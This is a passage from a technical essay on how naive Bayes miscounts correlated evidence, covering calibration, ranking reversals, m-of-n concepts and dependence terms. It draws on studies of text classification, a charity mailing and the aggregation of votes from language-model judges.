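The correlation ρ can also be negative, in which case the divisor is less than 1 and the true evidence is stronger than the naive Bayes estimate. Suppose three signals each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and a pairwise correlation of −0.3. Naive Bayes gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. The divisor is 0.4, so the correct odds are 181 to 1, or 99.5%. The signals give stronger evidence together than independent signals would because their errors tend to cancel. When one is too high, the others are likely to be too low.

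Medical tests can complement each other in this way. Suppose two tests each detect 80% of patients with a disease. If their misses are independent, at least one test detects 96% of these patients. But if each test detects all the patients that the other misses, the pair detects 100%. Two negative results then rule out the disease, although naive Bayes would still assign it some probability. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the general rule that when a positive result on either test counts as a positive diagnosis, a negative correlation between the tests among sick patients raises the share of them that the pair detects.

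Negative correlation also explains why naive Bayes was underconfident about the document that needed two signatures.

The larger a group of signals is, the less negative their correlations can all be. In the equal-correlation model, ρ must be greater than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three signals and about −0.01 for 100. Three people can't all disagree with one another on a yes-or-no question, and similarly, many signals can't all have strongly opposing errors. But they can easily all have similar errors, for example because they come from the same source.

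The sign of a correlation can also mislead, because it depends on how the features are coded. Suppose a data set records eye color in two yes-or-no features, "brown" and "not brown". Their correlation is −1, but the second feature adds no information to the first, so naive Bayes squares the likelihood ratio and becomes overconfident. For the formula to apply, both features must be coded so that a higher value favors the same hypothesis, which makes their correlation +1.

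Williams (2024), in *Naïve Bayes Classifiers and One-hot Encoding of Categorical Variables*, studied this kind of coding error for variables with more than two values. Eye color might become four features, one each for brown, gray, blue and green. Exactly one is "yes" for any person, and naive Bayes wrongly treats the three "no" answers as further evidence. Williams generated random problems with four classes and a single variable of this kind, so the correct probabilities were known.

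| Possible values of the variable | Miscoding raised the top probability | Miscoding changed the leading class |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.0% of cases | 12.3% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 74.7% | 2.5% |

The leading class was more likely to change when its correct probability was low. In Williams's experiment, the miscoding inflated confidence far more often than it changed the chosen class. The experiment used only one variable, though, so only the prior could conflict with the evidence.

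Double counting therefore often causes overconfidence, though it doesn't have to. Overconfidence does appear to be typical of real data. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, a comparison of several learning methods, found that naive Bayes pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1, while boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, push them away from both extremes.

### News stories and document length

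Text is especially prone to double counting because every word can serve as a feature and a document may contain hundreds of words. Bennett argues in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* (2000) that naive Bayes's probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially fast as documents get longer. If each word multiplies the odds of a topic by 1.1 on average, 100 words multiply them by about 14,000 and 200 words by about 190 million. This growth would be correct if every word added new information, but later words often repeat information from earlier ones.

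Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a story is about wheat, and the story contains "grain", "harvest" and "bushels". Each word is rare in stories about other subjects, so naive Bayes treats finding all three in such a story as extremely unlikely. But a story about corn could easily contain all three. Since a story containing "grain" could be about another crop, "harvest" and "bushels" then add much less evidence for wheat than they would on their own.

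Kołcz and Chowdhury (2005) found in *Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs* that naive Bayes misclassified some documents with log odds in the hundreds. This happened in three collections, including one of Reuters news stories. In natural logarithms, log odds of 100 mean odds of about 10⁴³ to 1, so a classifier whose confidence was justified would practically never be wrong at that level.

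Dependence between words only partly explains the overconfidence. Kołcz and Chowdhury found that the most confident mistakes tended to involve documents whose words were rare in the training data. The likelihood ratio of a word that appears in only a few training documents is unreliable and can be very large by chance. Such errors would occur even if the words were independent.

Bennett tried to counter the excessive growth of the odds by fitting a formula that slows it down. A common way to correct overconfident scores is to fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts them to probabilities:

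probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where s is the naive log odds. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the probability as it was, and a value of a between 0 and 1 makes it less extreme. In the equal-correlation model with even priors, the ideal value of a is 1/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], or 0.27 for ten signals with a correlation of 0.3.

An increasing sigmoid keeps the stories within a topic in the same order, but it can change which ones are above the cutoff. For a rare topic, lowering all the probabilities can reduce squared error while leaving hardly any stories above 50%.

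A sigmoid may also have the wrong shape for naive Bayes. In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) report that naive Bayes scores are often heavily skewed, and that fitting a sigmoid to skewed scores can easily make the probabilities worse.

Differences in document length create a further problem, because the right correction depends on the number of signals. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and one case has ten signals with likelihood ratios of 2, while another has five signals with ratios of 3. Naive Bayes gives the first case odds of 1,024 to 1 and the second 243 to 1, but the correct odds are 6.5 to 1 and 12 to 1. It still picks the right hypothesis in both cases, but it ranks them in the wrong order because it overstates the odds more for the first.

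Errors of this kind are serious when a classifier must not miss anything. Kołcz and Chowdhury considered filters that must catch every document on a target topic, regardless of false alarms. The cutoff must be low enough to include the target document with the lowest score, so a single confident mistake can let in many irrelevant documents. On the Reuters collection, naive Bayes could exclude only 47% of the irrelevant documents on average. A version that adjusted each score according to how much new training data it would take to reverse the decision excluded 67%. Since this test depends only on the order of the documents, naive Bayes's confident mistakes had damaged its ranking as well as its calibration.

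### The charity mailing

*Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) separates ranking from calibration more cleanly. It used data from a 1998 data-mining contest about people who had previously given to a charity. The task was to decide whom to ask for another donation, when each request cost $0.68 and only about 5% of people would give. The classifiers learned from data on 95,412 people and made decisions about another 96,367. Every person had the same seven features, so the examples did not differ in length.

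Naive Bayes ranked the likely donors near the top. Zadrozny and Elkan measured this with lift, which compares the share of donors among the highest-scoring people with the share in the whole group. If 10% of the highest scorers donate when the overall rate is 5%, the lift is 2. They describe naive Bayes's lift as excellent on both the training and test data.

The naive Bayes probabilities were much less useful. To correct them, Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the training cases by score and divided them into ten bins of equal size. They replaced each score with the share of people in its bin who had donated. Binning adds no information about individuals and doesn't change their order, except that everyone in the same bin gets the same probability.

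| Probabilities used | Squared error | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Original naive Bayes | 0.10111 | $9,531 |
| Zero for everyone (ask nobody) | 0.10113 | $0 |
| One for everyone (ask everybody) | 1.89886 | $10,560 |
| Base rate for everyone | 0.09602 | $12,252 |
| Binned naive Bayes | 0.09528 | $14,642 |

(These squared errors are twice the Brier score as defined earlier, because Zadrozny and Elkan add the errors for donating and not donating.)

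By squared error, the original naive Bayes probabilities were worse than predicting the base rate for everyone and barely better than predicting that nobody would donate. The charity would also have made more money by writing to everyone than by using those probabilities to choose whom to write to. Binning reduced the squared error by only about 6% but raised the profit by 54%, to within $100 of the study's best method, which used a decision tree.

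The profit depended so much on the probabilities because people give different amounts. A letter is worth sending if

probability of donating × expected donation > $0.68

The break-even probability is therefore $0.68 divided by the expected donation, which differs from person to person. Suppose Ana would give $10 and Ben would give $20. The base rate is 5%, and naive Bayes counts all the evidence about each of them twice.

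| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| True probability | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Correct decision | Don't write | Write |
| Probability after double counting | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| Resulting decision | Write | Don't write |

Double counting leaves Ana correctly ranked above Ben, but the charity makes the wrong decision about each of them. It should write to Ben and not to Ana, although Ana is more likely to donate, so even a perfect ranking would not be enough to make the right decisions.

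If everyone gave the same amount, the charity would only need a ranking. It could write to the people at the top and use past campaigns to decide how far down the list to go. It would not matter whether a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of donating or a 12% chance, since everyone would have the same cutoff. When donations vary, the cutoff differs from person to person, so the charity needs to know what probability each score corresponds to.

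The base-rate strategy gave everyone a probability of donating of about 5%, so letters went only to people with an expected donation above roughly $13.50. It made $12,252 without any information about who was likely to donate. The original naive Bayes probabilities contained such information, but their values were so distorted that they led to worse decisions than the base-rate strategy.

Zadrozny and Elkan caution that a single split into training and test data can't establish whether small differences between methods are significant. They therefore repeated the comparison on data from another contest, the CoIL challenge. Naive Bayes had a squared error of 0.134 on this data, compared with 0.112 for always predicting the base rate and 0.119 for predicting no positive cases. Binning reduced the error of naive Bayes to 0.107, the lowest of any method they tried. They could not calculate profits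 because they had no cost information for this data set.

Calibration also matters when a naive Bayes probability is used in a further calculation. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* gives the example of labeling names in a sentence, where each word's label affects its neighbors' labels. "New York" is a place, but in "New York Times" it is part of an organization's name, so a program that labels the whole phrase has to weigh the evidence about each word against the evidence about the others. If the program is 99.9% sure that "York" belongs to a place name when it should be 87% sure, that estimate can outweigh correct evidence from the next word.

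## The case that double counting also changes the order

With equal priors, counting every item of evidence the same number of times does not change which hypothesis leads. But evidence is rarely repeated so uniformly. A forecaster may hear an argument from five people and the rebuttal from one. The prior is also counted only once, however often the evidence repeats. Double counting then enlarges some terms in the sum of log odds but not the opposing ones, which can change the sign of the total.

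### A repeated item against a better one

Suppose the prior odds of H are even, item A favors H by 2 to 1, and an independent item C opposes it by 3 to 1. The correct odds are 2 to 3, so H has a probability of 40% and its rival leads. If naive Bayes counts A twice, the odds become 4 to 3 and H leads at 57%, even though C is stronger evidence than A. If it counts A five times, the odds become 32 to 3 and H's probability rises to 91%.

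The order of cases can change too. Suppose A and C are yes-or-no features, and the absence of each is as strong as its presence but points the other way. There are then four kinds of case, with these probabilities of H:

| Features present | Correct | A counted twice | A counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 86% | 92% | 99% |
| Neither | 60% | 43% | 9% |
| A and C | 40% | 57% | 91% |
| C only | 14% | 8% | 1% |

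Counting A twice reverses the order of the middle two rows, which make up about 42% of all cases. A classifier that used both features correctly would err on 25% of cases. Naive Bayes errs on 33%, the same as a classifier that ignored C.

The comparison that Domingos and Pazzani made for a single duplicate extends to any number of copies. Let p again be the probability of H given A alone, and q the probability of H given C alone. The correct rule chooses H when q > 1 − p. If naive Bayes counts A k times, it chooses H when

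p^k × q > (1 − p)^k × (1 − q), which simplifies to q > (1 − p)^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

In the example, p is 2/3 and q is 0.25. H leads when q is above a threshold, which is 0.33 under the correct rule, 0.20 when A counts twice and 0.03 when it counts five times. H therefore leads in the last two cases but not under the correct rule.

The next table shows how the number of copies affects the choice if all combinations of p and q are equally likely. The last column gives the naive probability of H from A alone when p is 2/3.

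| Times A is counted | Combinations where the leading hypothesis changes | Naive probability from A alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 14% | 89% |
| 5 | 18% | 97% |
| 10 | 22% | 99.9% |
| Limit | 25% | 100% |

With enough copies of A, naive Bayes picks whichever hypothesis A favors. This is the wrong choice when C disagrees with A and is stronger. C disagrees in half of all combinations and is stronger in half of those, so the share of wrong choices has a limit of 25%. On the unit square, the region of wrong choices grows until it fills two triangles with an area of 1/8 each. Meanwhile, every copy adds the same amount to the log odds, so confidence grows without limit.

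After the first few copies, further repetition raises confidence much more than it changes choices. But the 25% ceiling applies only when there is one other item. With ten independent items in all, whose log odds are drawn from the same bell curve centered on zero, the ceiling is about 40%. It approaches 50% as the number of items grows, because the direction of any one item becomes little better than chance as a guide to the direction of the total.

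Many copies can also reverse cases that are not close. Counting A five times instead of once multiplies the odds by an extra 2⁴, or 16. If C opposes H by 30 to 1, the correct odds for H are 1 to 15, and the rival hypothesis has a probability of 94%. Naive Bayes computes odds of 32 to 30 and predicts H.

### Redundant features in real data

Langley and Sage (1994), in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, illustrate the problem with a class whose members have at least two of three features. If all eight combinations are equally common, each feature present favors membership by 3 to 1, and each feature absent counts against it by 3 to 1. Naive Bayes classifies all eight combinations correctly. Langley and Sage state that if the data include one redundant copy of a feature, naive Bayes will always misclassify one of the eight, however many training cases it has.

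The copy produces two ties. A case with only the copied feature gets odds of 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, and a case with only the other two features gets odds of 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1. A fixed rule for breaking ties gets one of these right and the other wrong. With a second copy, naive Bayes misclassifies both with 75% confidence, even though the three original features determine membership.

Langley and Sage tested a remedy on six UCI data sets. Their program starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves accuracy on the training data. It also adds features that leave accuracy unchanged, and stops when any remaining feature would lower it. Accuracy rose noticeably on voting records, mushrooms and chess endgames, where naive Bayes had done worse than C4.5. It stayed about the same on soybean diseases, breast cancer and DNA sequences, where naive Bayes had done better.

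They attribute the gains to the removal of redundant features, but the program selects features by accuracy and never measures redundancy, so it may have fixed other problems as well. The low average dependence in the voting and chess data is consistent with their explanation, because a few features can overlap heavily in a data set where most do not. In Domingos and Pazzani's measurements, the most dependent pair of features scored about 6 times the average in the voting data and about 25 times the average in the chess data.

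In *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*, Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003) give a simple example of repetition favoring one class. A program must decide whether a document is about Boston or San Francisco. "San" and "Francisco" nearly always occur together, but naive Bayes counts them as two pieces of evidence. If a document mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times, naive Bayes counts five words for Boston and six for San Francisco, so it picks San Francisco.

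Rennie and colleagues' remedy is to scale each class's word weights to the same total size. Together with a correction for classes with unequal amounts of training data, this raised accuracy from 58.2% to 88.9% on one collection. On newsgroup posts, where the classes had equal amounts, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 85.7%, so most of the larger gain probably came from the correction for unequal data.

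### Votes by language models

A majority vote is a naive Bayes calculation in which the priors are even and every voter is equally reliable. If many voters share a mistake, they can outvote a better-informed one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports such a result from a 2026 benchmark of 15 models, where the majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

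Part of this shortfall may come from giving weak and strong models equal votes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) accounts for this by comparing two ways of combining votes from six language-model judges. The first is a naive Bayes rule that gives more weight to more reliable judges. The second also estimates how pairs of judges vote together, and lets that pattern depend on the true answer.

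| Task | Naive Bayes weights | Dependence included |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 61% | 68% |

Both methods use the same votes, so an eight-point gap in accuracy means they chose different answers for at least 8% of the items. The program has to estimate the judges' reliability without seeing the correct answers, and some of the gap may come from errors in those estimates.

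A better rule for combining votes can't recover all the information lost to shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models contained only about 2.2 independent votes' worth of information and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. It attributes this to overlap in the votes themselves and argues that no weighting could extract a third independent vote. However, the method of combining votes did matter, at least on Balasubramanian and colleagues' three tasks.

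### Inflated evidence against a contrary prior

Double counting can change which hypothesis leads even when every item of evidence points the same way. In the earlier example of ten equally correlated signals, naive Bayes put the evidence for H at 1,000 to 1, when its correct strength was about 6.5 to 1. With even priors, H leads under both figures.

If the prior odds of H are 1 to 20, naive Bayes multiplies them by 1,000 and gets 50 to 1, or 98%. The correct calculation multiplies them by 6.5 and gets about 1 to 3, or 24%. Naive Bayes therefore ranks H above the alternative, even though the alternative is about three times as likely.

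The only error is overestimating the strength of the evidence. H needs evidence stronger than 20 to 1 to overcome the prior, and the error pushes the estimate past that threshold, so the error in confidence itself changes the order. The same happens for any prior odds against H between 6.5 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. The prior weighs against H as C weighed against the copies of A, and naive Bayes counts each only once.

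More signals make this worse. If each one has a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own, five are enough for naive Bayes to overcome a prior of 1 to 20, giving odds of 32 to 20. With a correlation of 0.3, the correct combined likelihood ratio never exceeds about 10 to 1, so no number of such signals should make H the leading hypothesis.

Repeated medical tests for a rare disease have this structure. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes a disease so rare that one positive result is negligible evidence of it, but repeating the test eventually gives a clear and accurate diagnosis if the results are conditionally independent. Suppose one person in 100 has the disease and a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. After three positive results, naive Bayes gives odds of 1,000 to 99, or 91%. But if the test would give the same person the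 same result every time, the second and third results add no evidence. The correct odds are still 10 to 99, or 9%, and the patient is probably healthy.

Rennie and colleagues found that in text classification the evidence from the words tends to overpower the prior, and they gave every class the same prior. In one experiment, the proportion of Reuters training stories about barley implied prior odds of about 1 to 230, but the classifier made fewer errors with prior odds of about 1 to 10⁴¹. They think the independence assumption had probably created a strong bias toward barley. However, they chose this as their most extreme example, and the experiment used very light smoothing, which also exaggerates the evidence from rare words.

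Exaggerated evidence can also lead to the wrong decision when one kind of error is worse than the other. If wrongly accepting a claim is 20 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, acceptance requires odds above 20 to 1. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that positive dependence between the agents' errors can change how many votes a committee should require. The paper fits a model to votes from 28 language models on four tasks and uses it to choose a threshold based on how bad false acceptance and false rejection are.

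### Classes that require m of n features

Dependence can cause wrong choices even when no feature repeats another. An *m-of-n concept* is a class whose members have at least m of n yes-or-no features. Langley and Sage's example was a 2-of-3 concept. The earlier class, in which naive Bayes wrongly included cases with six or seven features, was an 8-of-25 concept.

If all combinations are equally common, about 97.8% of them have at least eight features, so the prior odds of membership are about 45 to 1. Each feature is present in 50.5% of members and 26.2% of non-members. For a case with j features, naive Bayes therefore computes

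odds of membership = 45.2 × (0.505/0.262)^j × (0.495/0.738)^(25 − j)

| Features present | Naive probability of membership | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | Not a member |
| 6 | 54% | Not a member |
| 7 | 77% | Not a member |
| 8 | 91% | Member |

These errors affect only 2% of all combinations, but they include 91% of the non-members. Naive Bayes classifies 98.0% of combinations correctly, hardly better than the 97.8% it would get right by accepting every combination.

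The features are dependent because the class limits their total. A non-member can have at most seven, so having one makes the others slightly less likely. Naive Bayes does not account for this limit, so it greatly overestimates how much the number of features varies. It implies that 35% of non-members and 1.7% of members have six or seven features, when the true figures are 91% and zero. With prior odds of 45 to 1 in favor of membership, these two errors make membership the leading hypothesis.

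When membership is rare, naive Bayes makes the opposite mistake and rejects members. Domingos and Pazzani report that for the 17-of-25 concept, it rejects cases with 17 or 18 features. These cases make up about 86% of the members.

### Moving the cutoff

Defenders of naive Bayes have a good reply, because its errors in the 8-of-25 example don't disturb the order of the cases. Zhang and Su prove that the same is true of all m-of-n concepts when all combinations are equally common. Their proof uses only the naive score for membership:

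P(member) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j)

where a is the share of members that have a given feature. Since a is greater than 1/2, the score rises with j, the number of features present.

To get a probability, naive Bayes divides this score by the sum of the scores for membership and non-membership. The score for non-membership also changes with j, but the ordering result still holds for these probabilities. Let b be the share of non-members that have a given feature. Each extra feature raises the odds of membership if a is greater than b. This is always true, because members have at least m of the n features, so a is at least m/n, while non-members have at most m − 1, so b is at most (m − 1)/n. In the 8-of-25 concept, each extra feature multiplies the odds by about 2.9.

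A different cutoff, anywhere between 77% and 91%, therefore classifies every example of the 8-of-25 concept correctly. Domingos and Pazzani wrote a version of naive Bayes that adds a constant to the score of one class, choosing the constant that gives the highest accuracy on the training data. After training on all possible examples, it made no mistakes on any m-of-n concept with fewer than 18 features. On the mushroom data, it raised average accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%.

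Finding the right cutoff requires cases with known outcomes. Lachiche and Flach (2003) also argue, in *Improving accuracy and cost of two-class and multi-class probabilistic classifiers*, that when the independence assumption fails, the rule for turning naive Bayes's probabilities into choices must be learned from data. They propose choosing this rule with an ROC curve, which shows the trade-off between correct and false acceptances at every cutoff.

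A new cutoff can't correct every error if double counting has changed the order of the cases. In the 2-of-3 concept with one feature counted three times, a non-member that has only this feature gets odds of 3 to 1 in favor of membership, while a member that has only the other two gets 1 to 3. Any cutoff that accepts the member also accepts the non-member, so the best cutoff only reduces the errors from two of the eight combinations to one.

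More evidence doesn't necessarily help either. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that naive Bayes can keep making errors as the number of judges grows without limit, even if each judge is better than chance and another rule could reach near-perfect accuracy from the same votes. Suppose many judges vote on whether comments are toxic. On a harmless comment, 30% vote "toxic". On most toxic comments, 90% do, but one in five uses coded language that most judges miss, so only 10% vote "toxic".

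Naive Bayes uses only each judge's overall record, so fewer "toxic" votes always raise its estimate that a comment is harmless. It therefore misclassifies the coded comments, and with a large panel it assigns the wrong label a probability near 1. A rule based on the whole pattern of votes would classify them correctly, because harmless comments get 30% "toxic" votes and almost never 10%. No single cutoff on the naive Bayes score can separate harmless comments from toxic ones, because the harmless comments score between the two kinds of toxic comments.

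## Whether the overlap favours one hypothesis

In the last example, naive Bayes failed because the judges' votes depended on one another when a comment was toxic but not when it was harmless. When dependence affects both hypotheses alike, naive Bayes can still give exactly the right answer.

### The dependence term

Let E be all the evidence together, and let ∏P(e | H) be the product of separate probabilities that naive Bayes uses in place of P(E | H). For either hypothesis,

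P(E | H) = ∏P(e | H) × [P(E | H) / ∏P(e | H)]

The fraction in brackets states how many times more often the items occur together than they would if they were independent. Dividing the equation for H₁ by the equation for H₂ and taking logarithms gives

true log likelihood ratio = naive sum + dependence term

where

dependence term = log [P(E | H₁) / ∏P(e | H₁)] − log [P(E | H₂) / ∏P(e | H₂)]

Zhang proves the same identity for odds, with one factor for each feature. Each factor compares how much the other features change that feature's probability in one class with how much they change it in the other class.

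Suppose that on days when the bridge is closed, each of the two neighbors tells a friend so 40% of the time, and that on days when it is open, each mistakenly reports it closed 20% of the time. Each report of a closure then has a likelihood ratio of 2. With even priors, naive Bayes puts the odds of closure at 4 to 1 after two such reports, regardless of how the reports are connected. The base-2 logarithms of the two likelihood ratios sum to 2.

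| Connection between the reports | Both report if closed | Both report if open | Dependence term | Correct odds of closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, once the state of the bridge is known | 16% | 4% | 0 | 4 to 1 |
| Rain keeps both neighbors at home on half of all days | 32% | 8% | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4 to 1 |
| One neighbor always repeats the other | 40% | 20% | 1.3 − 2.3 = −1 | 2 to 1 |
| False reports all come from a shared rumor | 16% | 20% | 0 − 2.3 = −2.3 | 4 to 5 |
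| Only half of closures have a sign that both can see | 32% | 4% | 1 − 0 = 1 | 8 to 1 |

In the second row, the reports are strongly dependent, because one report shows that the neighbours went out that day. But this makes a second report twice as likely whether the bridge is open or closed, so the term is zero. Naive Bayes therefore gets both the leading hypothesis and the confidence right.

In the third row, the term has the opposite sign to the naive sum but is smaller in magnitude, so closure is still favoured and naive Bayes is overconfident. If the term is the same fraction of the sum in every case, as in the equal-correlation model, the ranking of the cases is also unchanged.

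The rumor reverses the answer. If the bridge is open, the neighbors either both report a closure or both say nothing, and two false reports are more common than two true ones. The term opposes the naive sum and exceeds it, so naive Bayes chooses the wrong hypothesis. (A single report would prove that the bridge is closed, because a false rumor always reaches both neighbors.)

In the last row, the term has the same sign as the sum, so naive Bayes is underconfident. Because true reports tend to come in pairs and false ones do not, agreement between reports is itself evidence of a closure.

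With uneven priors, the leading hypothesis changes only if the term outweighs the naive sum and the log prior odds combined.

According to Zhang, naive Bayes chooses the wrong class only if the dependence between features favours the right class by more than the correct odds do. If the correct odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a class, for example, naive Bayes rejects it only if the dependence alone favours it by more than 3 to 1.

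### Why repeating one item is never neutral

If one item is an exact copy of another, the two occur together as often as either occurs alone. The fraction in brackets is then P(e | H) / P(e | H)², or 1 / P(e | H), and the dependence term is

log [1 / P(e | H₁)] − log [1 / P(e | H₂)] = −log LR

where LR is the likelihood ratio of the item. The term removes exactly what the copy added. It is zero only if the likelihood ratio is 1, in which case the item was no evidence to begin with.

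Although the copying in the third row of the table is complete whether the bridge is open or closed, it affects the two hypotheses differently. A pair of reports is 2.5 times as common as independence would predict if the bridge is closed, and 5 times as common if it is open. The rarer an item is under a hypothesis, the more naive Bayes underestimates the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis when it treats a copy as independent.

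The same is true of partial copying. Suppose the second neighbor repeats the first on a share r of days and otherwise reports independently. If each neighbor reports with probability p, both report with probability p[r + (1 − r)p]. Dividing by p² gives

r/p + (1 − r)

Copying raises the probability of two agreeing reports by a larger factor under the hypothesis with the smaller p, so accounting for it always weakens the evidence from the reports. With r = 1/2, both neighbors report on 28% of days if the bridge is closed and 12% if it is open. The correct odds are therefore 2.3 to 1, between the 2 to 1 for one report and the 4 to 1 for two independent reports. As long as copying is equally common under both hypotheses, it cannot reverse what two agreeing reports support. A reversal requires opposing evidence or an opposing prior. For example, item C outweighed A until naive Bayes counted A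 twice.

Repeated evidence for one hypothesis can also offset repeated evidence for the other. The fraudulent email had likelihood ratios of 2, 3 and 1/2. If naive Bayes counts both the 2 and the 1/2 twice, the odds are 4 × 3 × 1/4 = 3 to 1, which is correct. The two copies have dependence terms of −1 and +1, which add up to zero.

### When dependence is even or cancels

Zhang lists three ways the total dependence term can be zero. The features can be independent, each feature's dependence can be the same in both classes, or the dependencies that favor one class can cancel those that favor the other. Zhang concludes that the distribution of dependence between the classes affects classification, and that the strength of the dependence alone does not.

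The identity supports this conclusion for any single case, but dependence that favors neither hypothesis in one case usually favors one in the next. Suppose that rain still keeps both neighbors at home on half of all days, and that one neighbor reports a closure while the other says nothing. Naive Bayes gives odds of 3 to 2 in favor of closure, but the correct odds are 2 to 3, so the rain now changes the leading hypothesis, although it did no harm when both neighbors reported. The report shows that both neighbors went out, and a neighbor who goes out when the bridge is closed reports it 80% of the time, so the other neighbor's silence is stronger evidence against closure than naive Bayes assumes.

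This problem is general. For two dependent yes-or-no features, algebra shows that the term can be zero for all four combinations of values only if neither feature is informative on its own.

Zhang also offers a theorem about two normally distributed features as evidence that dependences may cancel out. Under the first of its two alternative conditions, the true log odds are the naive log odds divided by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation. This is the equal-correlation formula for two signals, in which the dependence changes only the confidence and does not cancel. The second condition is impossible to meet because it requires the covariance of the two features to exceed their variance.

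The paper contains no measurements of how often dependence is even or cancels in real data. Kuncheva wrote two years later that there was little evidence for the hypothesis that the distribution of dependence matters more than its magnitude.

### Equal covariances

Kuncheva became interested in the question through veterinary medicine. Experts had estimated how often each sign of BSE, a fatal brain disease, appears in cattle with and without the disease, but there were no data on individual animals. Naive Bayes was the only reasonable option, and nobody could test it, so Kuncheva asked how much dependence it could tolerate.

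Kuncheva proves that naive Bayes always makes the best choice if there are two yes-or-no features, the classes are equally common, and the covariance of the features is the same in both classes. Covariance here is the difference between how often both features are present and how often they would both be present if they were independent. Calling it c,

P(both present | H) = P(e₁ | H) × P(e₂ | H) + c

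The same c is added if both features are absent and subtracted if only one is present. If c is equal in both classes, it cancels when one class's probability is subtracted from the other's, so the class with the higher naive score also has the higher true probability.

The difference between the two probabilities stays the same, but their ratio changes. Suppose c is 0.08 for the two neighbors, whether the bridge is open or closed. Both neighbors then report on 24% of days when it is closed and 12% when it is open. The correct odds are 2 to 1, but naive Bayes gives 4 to 1. If only the first neighbor reports, the probabilities are 16% and 8%. The correct odds are still 2 to 1, but naive Bayes gives 3 to 2. So naive Bayes is overconfident when the reports agree and underconfident when they conflict, but it classifies both cases correctly.

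The proof fails if the classes are not equally common, because the prior multiplies c by a different amount for each class. With prior odds of 1 to 3 for closure, two reports should produce odds of 2 to 3, but naive Bayes gives 4 to 3 and predicts closure.

It also fails with three features. Kuncheva constructed two equally common classes in which every pair of features has the same covariance in both classes (−0.0434, 0.0230 and 0.0880). For a case with none of the three features, the probabilities are:

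| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the case | 0.2706 | 0.2856 |
| Naive Bayes estimate | 0.2226 | 0.1974 |

Class 2 is slightly more probable, but naive Bayes chooses class 1. Kuncheva's figures imply that it also chooses the less probable class for five of the other seven combinations. Its overall error rate is 47.9%, compared with a best possible rate of 41.5%.

Dependence among all three features at once causes the reversal in the table. In class 2, the three features are absent together about four percentage points more often than their separate frequencies and pairwise covariances can explain. In class 1, this excess is less than a tenth of a point. Someone who checked only the overlap between each pair of features would miss this difference.

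Equal covariances still helped in simulations. The table compares the unrestricted random problems described earlier with problems that Kuncheva restricted to equal covariances:

| Random problems | Naive Bayes wrong about at least one combination | Average increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, no restriction | 32% | 1.35 points |
| Two features, equal covariances | 13% | 0.18 points |
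| Three features, no restriction | 92% | 5.64 points |
| Three features, equal covariances | 57% | 1.57 points |

The two-feature problems had random priors, which is why some errors remained with equal covariances. The three-feature problems had even priors, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

Among the three-feature problems with equal covariances, naive Bayes did best when a measure of three-way dependence was also similar in the two classes. Having a similar overall amount of dependence in both classes made no visible difference.

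### What random problems can show

The percentages in Kuncheva's table depend on how the problems were generated. In the unrestricted problems, the probabilities for one class were unrelated to those for the other, so dependence was similar in both classes only by chance. Real dependence often has a cause that operates under both hypotheses, as the rain did, but other causes operate under only one, as the rumor did. We cannot learn from random problems which kind is more common among medical symptoms, words or arguments.

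Random divisions of cases into classes also become less realistic as the number of features grows. With two yes-or-no features, a rule that adds up one weight per feature, as naive Bayes does, can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible ways of dividing the feature combinations into two classes. With four features, it can reproduce only 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%. *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (2013) notes that this share becomes vanishingly small, and conjectures that naive Bayes should therefore get worse with more observations unless there is a compelling reason to think the observations are conditionally independent. But in a random division, the class of one combination is unrelated to the classes of similar combinations, whereas a patient with four symptoms of a disease usually resembles a patient with five.

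*The Mysterious Optimality of Naive Bayes* proves that naive Bayes has the smallest average error if every possible correlation between the features is equally likely. This supports using it when nothing is known about the correlations, but not when someone knows that two reports have the same source, because the possible correlations are then no longer equally likely.

The simulations are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how often it occurs. Both the algebra and the random draws show that similar covariances help when there are two features. However, the pattern did not hold in the real data that Kuncheva and Hoare examined later in *Error-Dependency Relationships for the Naïve Bayes Classifier with Binary Features*. They took 23 data sets, converted every feature to yes-or-no form and reduced each problem to two classes. For each data set, they found the pair of features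 whose dependence differed most between the classes. If such differences harm naive Bayes, its accuracy should have been lower where they were larger, but the correlation between accuracy and the largest difference was +0.72.

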